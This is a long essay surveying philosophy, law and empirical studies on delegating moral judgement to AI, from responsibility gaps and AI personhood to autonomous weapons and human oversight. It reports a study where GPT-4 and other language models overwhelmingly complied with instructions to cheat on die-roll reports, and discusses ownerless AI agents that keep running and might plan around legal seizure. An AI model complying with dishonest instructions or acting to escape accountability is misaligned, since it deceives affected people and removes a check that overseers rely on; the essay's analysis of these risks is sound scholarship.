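In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, Radanliev (2026) sides with the critics, arguing that gaps arise from human design choices and poor oversight. He says people have delegated authority to artificial agents in much the same way since antiquity, citing Talos, the bronze guardian of Crete in Greek myth, and the Golem of Jewish folklore. These stories show that the worry is old, but since Talos did not learn, they leave open whether learning machines raise a new problem.

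Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, goes further and argues that people should build machines as artefacts and take responsibility for them. In *Just an Artifact*, she and Kime describe AI programs as things that people design, commission and operate for a purpose. These programs can magnify our mistakes, as levers, pulleys and governments can. Their example of responsible use is detecting credit card fraud. A program flags a suspicious purchase and may block the card, but a member of staff then phones the customer, and the police don't arrest anyone based on the program's output alone.

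That arrangement closes the gap by keeping a person in charge of the serious decisions. It works less well when the machine is meant to operate without such a person. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He says nobody would need the program if someone were available to check every diagnosis.

Even then, the law can close part of Matthias's gap. Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were, so Ruth's family could get compensation from the hospitals without proving fault. But strict liability determines only who pays, not who deserves blame. If the hospitals took every reasonable precaution, her death may have been an accident for which nobody is to blame, like a death in a storm. Liability law can't close that part of the gap, and many people would find it hard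 to accept that nobody is to blame when the cause was an unjust ranking.

How large that part is depends on how often companies actually take every reasonable precaution. Matthias himself later stressed power over philosophy, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

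Some researchers want to build artificial moral agents, which are machines designed to make or act on moral judgements, whether or not they meet the stricter tests of agency. *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, made the best-known case for building them. Wallach and Allen argued that machines were becoming too independent for designers to foresee every situation they would face, so the machines would need some sensitivity to moral considerations. They thought designers could build this in without first giving machines consciousness or free will.

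In *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, Boyles (2018) argues that moral reasoning is a central human ability, so a machine with the full range of human abilities would have to include it. He also asks whether human values would survive if machines without them became more intelligent than people. But the orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could excel at moral reasoning without caring about morality, so the ability alone wouldn't ensure that human values survive.

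Boyles summarises three ways of building such a machine, which Wallach and Allen distinguish. In the top-down approach, programmers write in moral principles. The kidney program might maximise the total years of life gained, but it would then almost always pass over people like Ruth. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from experience, as a child does. It could study thousands of past decisions by transplant committees, but it would probably pick up their prejudices too. A hybrid starts with some fixed principles and learns the rest. It could learn to balance need against benefit while a fixed rule stopped it from considering race.

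The New Atlantis essay objects that programmers would have to "solve all of ethics" before they could guarantee that a machine would behave ethically. A guarantee would require that, but nobody demands one from a transplant surgeon. Moor points out that people make good ethical decisions without a complete procedure, and that a robot would not have to be perfect to be useful. He suggests that a robot might have distributed aid more competently and fairly than the officials who handled Hurricane Katrina.

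In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins find the usual reasons for building such machines unconvincing. These include claims that the machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm and that the public would trust them more. The paper calls for a moratorium on selling them until someone offers better reasons. It also argues that much of what people call machine morality is really safety, because a machine can be in a morally important situation without having to reason about it. For example, a box that carries a kidney to the operating theatre must keep it cold, but doesn't have to work out who should receive it.

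This works for the box but not as easily for the program that chooses the patient. Any way of ranking patients depends on a view of what is fair, so no ranking is merely safe. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that a committee should decide what is fair and the program should only do the arithmetic. That seems right for kidneys, where there is time to hold a meeting and cases are fairly similar. It is harder for a machine that has to handle many situations nobody planned for. Language models are such machines, and companies already sell them and try to train them to respond well to moral questions. A moratorium would now mean taking products off the market.

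### Legal persons that are not moral agents

The law can treat something as a person without regarding it as a moral agent. Companies can own property and go to court, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly because the local Māori people regard it as an ancestor. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

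Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and for now none should. Companies are groups of people, so courts can usually trace their decisions to somebody, whereas the makers of an AI system could use it to avoid responsibility. If the kidney program were a legal person, the hospitals could tell Ruth's family to sue the program, which owns nothing. Chesterman would rather require traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and insurance or other funds to pay for any harm.

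Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, doubt that there is any fact about what a person really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A machine might have the duty to pay for harm it causes without having the right to vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it was conscious. Their model is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner doesn't pay, the court can sell the ship.

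They apply this to an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be no one to sue, but a court could seize its money or order its software shut down.

This case is much stronger than the kidney program's, because Chesterman's remedies need a hospital or a company to apply them to, and an ownerless agent has neither. But the comparison with ships is imperfect, because arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, while seizing an ownerless agent's money puts pressure on nobody, unless the agent itself plans around the risk. The seizure would still compensate the victim and stop the agent. However, developers might release ownerless agents on purpose to escape liability for what the agents do. A legislature could reduce that danger by making it an offence to release an agent that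 nobody answers for, and by holding the agent itself liable only when investigators can't find whoever released it.

Leibo and colleagues therefore disagree with Chesterman less about today's systems than the word "person" suggests, since they all want somebody, or at least a fund, to pay the victim. None of their proposals would make the kidney program blameworthy for Ruth's death. Chesterman accepts that superintelligence might force lawyers to reconsider, because by then people might no longer decide who counts as a person.

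## The argument against handing moral judgement to machines

Some critics think people should make moral decisions themselves, even when a machine would choose well. A hospital network, for example, could let a program choose who gets a kidney even if everyone agreed that the program was not a moral agent. The critics fear that a society which hands such decisions to machines will end up without people who can make moral judgements or who take responsibility for the results. They would consider that society a failed civilisation, even if everything ran smoothly.

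The argument doesn't depend on a singularity. People could hand moral decisions to machines far less capable than themselves, or keep making those decisions themselves in a world with superintelligence.

### Weizenbaum's limit

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. A complaint about "everybody" could trigger a question about who in particular the person meant. People quickly confided in the program even though it understood nothing. This startled Weizenbaum and helped make him a critic of his own field. His family had fled Nazi Germany when he was 13, and he said that the way German academics had behaved under Hitler weighed heavily on him.

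In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions but argued that nobody should let them. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* also lists battlefield planning among his examples of tasks that computers shouldn't be given. He conceded that computers might sometimes reach the correct answer, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

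Suppose a woman asks for asylum because she fears that a militia will kill her if she goes home. A program predicts that she is telling the truth, because people from her region who hesitated as often as she did usually were. The prediction may be right, but it is based on how other people talked, not on what she said about the militia. A judge who granted asylum for that reason would have reached the right result without really hearing her.

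However, judges also generalise, for instance when they distrust people who contradict themselves, and a language model can take account of what she said about the militia. So it isn't clear that a computer must always decide on unacceptable grounds.

Weizenbaum also had a more modest reason, which Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" limits this objection to the technology of the time, so progress could overturn it. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he held that computers should be ruled out permanently, because he thought that people could program a machine to decide but that choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

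He also worried about responsibility. In 1972 he wrote that no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which left people with no basis for challenging it. Something similar later happened in Britain. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors took more than 900 people who ran local post offices to court over missing money, often relying on a faulty accounting system called Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence against it, and the defendants had no good way to get that evidence. People were still responsible, though this was hard to see, because they had built Horizon, defended it and brought the cases. A public inquiry later questioned them about it.

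### Digital humanism

In *Digital Humanism* (2022), the philosopher and former German culture minister Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld treat responsibility as the basis of a humane society. They welcome digital technology as a tool but deny that software can make moral judgements. Staudacher, in *Digital humanism*, summarises the underlying idea that people shape their own lives because they can weigh reasons, act on the better ones and answer for the result.

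Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think no formula can weigh conflicting moral duties. A teacher whose school is on fire has a duty to her class and another to her own child in the next room, and no common unit measures both. They also deny that anyone may weigh one life against another. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot can reach only one of two people in sinking cars. It saves a man with a 45% chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11% chance, although he shouts at it to save her. In their view, a program that makes such comparisons violates a basic principle of constitutional democracy.

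The principle that lives should not be weighed against each other has some support in law. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. But the principle applies equally to people and machines. Engineers could program a car never to weigh lives, and ministers and generals sometimes do weigh them. Even someone who refuses to compare lives may have to choose between them. A rescuer who can reach only one car still has to pick one, and the chance of survival seems a better guide than a coin toss.

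Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld take another example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a tourist, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot 20 villagers. The soldiers' leader offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one. A utilitarian program would compare one death with 20 and shoot. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think Jim incurs guilt whatever he does, and that anyone who sees only the arithmetic has missed something. That seems right, though Jim's guilt doesn't help the villagers. It might matter more in the long run, if people who feel guilty about necessary killing are slower to decide that killing is necessary.

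Staudacher also argues that AI can't really decide anything, because a decision is open until somebody makes it, while an algorithm follows rules that programming or training has already fixed. But this argument would also rule out some human decisions. An honest official will certainly refuse a bribe, and we still say she decided to.

The book makes a better point about self-driving cars. Lawmakers, managers and programmers make the moral judgement when they settle what the car will do, long before a crash, so nobody decides anything in the moment before it. They may judge better than a frightened driver because they have more time to think, but the driver no longer takes part in the judgement.

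### Lost skill and unearned authority

Shannon Vallor, who objects to calling machines "superhuman", wrote a 2015 paper about moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. She drew on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. Practice also gives them practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. A man who looks after his mother with dementia learns when to insist that she take her medicine and when to let her refuse. If a robot looks after her, he gets more sleep but may never learn this. Vallor did not think the loss was inevitable. A robot that did only the heavy physical work might leave him with more patience for the rest of her care.

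The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the loss of human skills in a 2015 essay for Edge, a website where scientists and philosophers write for the public. He thought the singularity had "the earmarks of an urban legend" and distracted people from a more immediate disaster, putting civilisation "on auto-pilot". Each step towards that disaster makes sense, because it would be silly to do long sums by hand or to ignore a navigation system that has better information about the roads than you do. Dennett even thought doctors would be morally obliged to use a program that diagnosed illness better than they did.

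Unlike Weizenbaum, Dennett had no objection to delegating to machines as long as people kept their own skills and didn't overestimate the machines. He worried about "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Machines are much more competent than they were in 2015, but people also trust them with much more, so the gap between their authority and their competence could have grown. Dennett's two conditions can also conflict, because a machine that is nearly always right gives people little reason to stay in practice.

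The religious version of the warning is less religious than it looks. In 2025 Paolo Benanti, the friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, defended it in an opinion piece, *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. The piece draws on *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), which came not from the Church but from an independent roundtable in Rome on September 12, and was addressed to the Pope, among others. Benanti was its scientific coordinator, and the other drafters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the musician will.i.am.

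The Italian-hosted copy of *Fraternity in the age of AI* says that "over-delegating decisions is morally unacceptable and must be legally prohibited". It doesn't define over-delegating, but says AI must never make life-or-death decisions, including in healthcare. Taken literally, this would forbid an implanted defibrillator from using AI to decide when to restart a heart, even though no doctor could approve the shock in time. Benanti argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that delegating the decision to take a life or imprison someone would strip the act of its moral weight. That is a plausible objection to letting a machine kill, but it supports a narrower rule, because it is a poor reason to stop a machine from saving someone.

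### Practice, delegation and institutions

Benanti thinks wisdom belongs to the soul, while Dennett thought machines were simply not good enough yet. But most of these warnings fit a common argument:

1. People keep the ability to judge morally by practising it.
2. When machines make the judgements, people stop practising.
3. Courts, hospitals, armies and governments need people who can judge and who answer for what they decide.
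4. Therefore wide delegation of moral judgement to machines undermines these institutions.

Whether people stop practising depends on how much they delegate. The judge in the asylum case could use a program in three ways.

| Degree of delegation | What the program does | What the judge does | Practice she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests an outcome, with reasons | Hears the woman and decides | Most of it, if she forms her own view first |
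| Decision with a human veto | Decides unless she intervenes | Looks for mistakes | Some, if she has enough time |
| Sole decision | Decides | Nothing | None |

Even when a judge can veto a program's decisions, the program can easily end up deciding alone. If she has to review 60 cases in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, and approving the program's answer is always the quickest option. She will still sign the decisions, so she will appear to be responsible for them.

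A hurried veto can also make the results worse. Suppose the program gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. The judge catches a fifth of those mistakes but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. She corrects 10 cases and spoils 19, leaving 59 wrong. If a better program gets only 10 cases wrong, she corrects 2 and spoils about 20, so the number of mistakes nearly triples. As machines improve, it becomes harder to defend a veto on grounds of accuracy, and its defenders need another reason.

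### Evidence on skill and honesty

The best evidence that people lose skills in this way comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

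A drop of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but the study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of it. It also measured a clinical skill, spotting growths on a screen, which takes constant visual attention. People practise moral judgement all day, at home as well as at work. A judge who stopped deciding asylum cases would still have to settle her children's quarrels. She might well get worse at deciding asylum cases, but the Polish result gives little reason to expect her to lose her moral judgement in general.

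In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. Each participant reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so honest reports would earn 35 cents on average and ten sixes would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

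| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine without spelling out the lie, which they would have to do if they told it to report every two as a six. The results were very similar in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate.

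The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. But most people who wrote rules were honest, even though they had many more ways to cheat, so the dial's design can't easily explain the whole pattern.

In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others acted as human agents who received them. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly complied. Telling the models not to cheat at this particular task worked best, but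 it usually didn't stop all of them. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

This evidence supports the premise about institutions, since many dishonest schemes need the help of subordinates, and some subordinates refuse. Replacing subordinates with obedient machines would remove that check even if nobody's judgement got worse. The evidence doesn't show that delegation damages moral judgement, because the participants presumably still knew that lying was wrong.

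Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a game in which everybody is likely to lose money if the group contributes too little to a common fund. Groups succeeded more often when their members chose artificial agents to play for them. One likely reason is that people had to commit in advance and couldn't withdraw later out of greed or distrust. Delegation can therefore help people keep to a good intention as well as hide a bad one, depending on what the machine lets them decide and when.

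### When people prefer the machine's advice

Few people would hand over moral decisions if machines gave obviously bad answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's answers to 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column, with those of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and the 17 people who responded from an expert panel of academics and clergy. Those who chose between the two answers without knowing who wrote them preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

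In a second experiment, with 642 people, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser before participants had seen any advice. Once they could read both answers, 53.2% of choices favoured Appiah's when participants knew which was his, and 46.3% when they didn't. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had already found that 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of people when they didn't know the source.

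Useful advice isn't always correct, and Meincke and colleagues had given GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so both sets of answers benefited from his style. Readers still had to judge for themselves which answer was better. These studies don't show that machines are wiser than ethicists, or that advice makes anyone less wise, but they suggest that people's reluctance to consult a machine about right and wrong weakens quickly once they see what it can do. If so, widespread delegation is a realistic prospect, and critics can't count on people's distaste to prevent it.

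### If the machine judged better than anyone

Human judgement is unreliable in some courts. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. If a program were fairer than these judges, insisting on human judgement would send some people back to their deaths.

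A single program could also be unfair on a larger scale. If one of 40 judges is biased against a group, that judge hears about 2.5% of the group's cases, and a colleague may notice. If every court uses the same biased program, the bias affects all of the group's cases, and there are no other judges to compare it with. Still, engineers can test a program on thousands of invented cases and correct it, which nobody can do with a judge.

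Societies already leave many moral decisions to courts, doctors and elected representatives, and most people never decide an asylum case. But the judges who decide these cases get practice in moral judgement, which nobody would get if every court left them to a machine. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, adds that citizens can delegate lawmaking safely only while they can still understand, criticise and replace their representatives. If they lost that ability, the country would be a democracy in name only.

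A government could deliberately keep some human judges in practice. If a country has 100,000 asylum cases a year and randomly assigns 5% to human judges, 25 judges would each hear 200. That would probably keep them skilled, and officials could compare their decisions with the program's. Yao would say this is not enough, because a few experts can keep their skills while the people affected by a decision still have no way to get reasons for it or challenge it. The government would also have to explain to some applicants why they got the less accurate judge.

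A machine might judge better than any person. Yao imagines AI that carries out every task flawlessly and argues that people would still need to set its goals, ask for reasons, contest decisions, refuse its help and take part in shared practices. Yao warns of "capacity dissolution", in which the results stay good but people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. But Yao assumes from the start that this AI has no rightful authority to choose goals, which someone who believes in a wise superintelligence would dispute.

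A more direct objection is that a machine would lack political legitimacy. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned how to give moral advice from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so somebody had to decide whose morality it would copy. A wiser machine might solve that problem and still lack the right to impose its answer, just as a surgeon who knows what is best for you may not operate without your consent. But the objection would be much weaker if voters consented to the machine by choosing it freely and could dismiss it at any time.

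However, they would need moral judgement of their own to know when to dismiss it. The die-roll experiment had a correct answer that researchers could check, but moral questions have no answer key, so people can tell that a machine judges well only by judging some cases themselves and considering its reasons. If they stop doing this, the machine could gradually go wrong, or its owners could quietly change it, and nobody would be able to notice. This is probably the best reason to keep people in practice, and it applies even if the machine is excellent when they start to trust it.

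Some philosophers also think that judging is part of living well. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) explains an Aristotelian argument by Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman. If a good human life consists partly in using practical wisdom, a perfect machine that made all our decisions would take away some of what makes our lives good. A parent who followed perfect instructions for raising a child would presumably feel this loss. But people value other things too, and a refugee would care more about getting a correct decision than about whether making it was good for the judge. The argument works best for decisions about one's own life.

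Yang thinks machines could even train practical wisdom. Machines can't bear responsibility, so in Yang's view people can't pass moral decisions on to them and will have to keep thinking, with the machine as a tireless partner to question them. This reason is less plausible than the conclusion, because people often do pass on decisions they ought to make themselves, as the participants with the dial seem to have done. But a program could put a trainee judge through hundreds of invented asylum cases and challenge her reasons each time, as a flight simulator lets pilots practise emergencies, though it would have to ask questions before it gave answers. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's related warning that AI makes it easier to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to become more intelligent.

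### Weapons that choose whom to kill

War is the hardest case, because mistakes are fatal and a slow decision can be fatal too. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
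2. The programmers can't fairly answer for the bombing if they could not predict it and had warned that the aircraft might choose wrongly.
3. The commander can't either, because the aircraft chose the target.
4. The aircraft can't, because nobody can punish it.
5. So using such weapons is wrong.

Autonomous weapons create the responsibility gap in its most serious form. One can blame the commander who deploys such a weapon, as one can blame whoever lets a tiger loose in a park. Sparrow thinks that holding the commander responsible becomes less fair as weapons become more independent. But an army could make this responsibility part of the job, so that officers accept it knowingly. A general who expects to stand trial for whatever a weapon does will probably use it sparingly.

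The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. If Arkin is right, Sparrow has to accept more deaths so that someone can be held responsible for them, which many people would find hard to defend to the families of the dead.

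However, human soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament, but key commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Leaders with an army of obedient machines would not have had that problem. Engineers can train machines to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controls them may be able to remove that training. This danger supports the civilisational claim better than Sparrow's argument does, because it remains even if the weapons never make a mistake.

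How much should be delegated to a machine depends on the weapon. Since 1980 US warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because sailors are often too slow. Few people object to letting a machine fire without human approval when its target is another machine. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. One good guess doesn't show that people are generally better at judging such warnings, but a machine with sole authority to respond could have started a war.

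In July 2026, after a conference at the Vatican, a group that included Nobel laureates called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Religion Watch's *On/File* reports that the text warned that AI could compress or displace human judgement in a crisis. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and a faster system would have left him no time to use his veto.

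Some evidence suggests that soldiers already leave moral judgement to machines when choosing targets for ordinary weapons. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each human target that an AI system called Lavender proposed in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the report is accurate, these officers had a formal veto but hardly exercised any judgement.

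Governments have begun to respond, though so far only vaguely. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

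The same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Even if the agreement exists, "involved" could describe a general who thinks for a day after reading a program's advice, or an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds.

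On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI in general, not only of weapons. His office says Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Control" is nearly as vague as "involved", because people can control a machine that decides alone if they can switch it off. A stricter rule could guarantee the officer who approves a strike a minimum time to review it, and require the officer to see evidence that the machine did not select and record a reason for the decision. Inspectors could check afterwards whether the rule had been followed.
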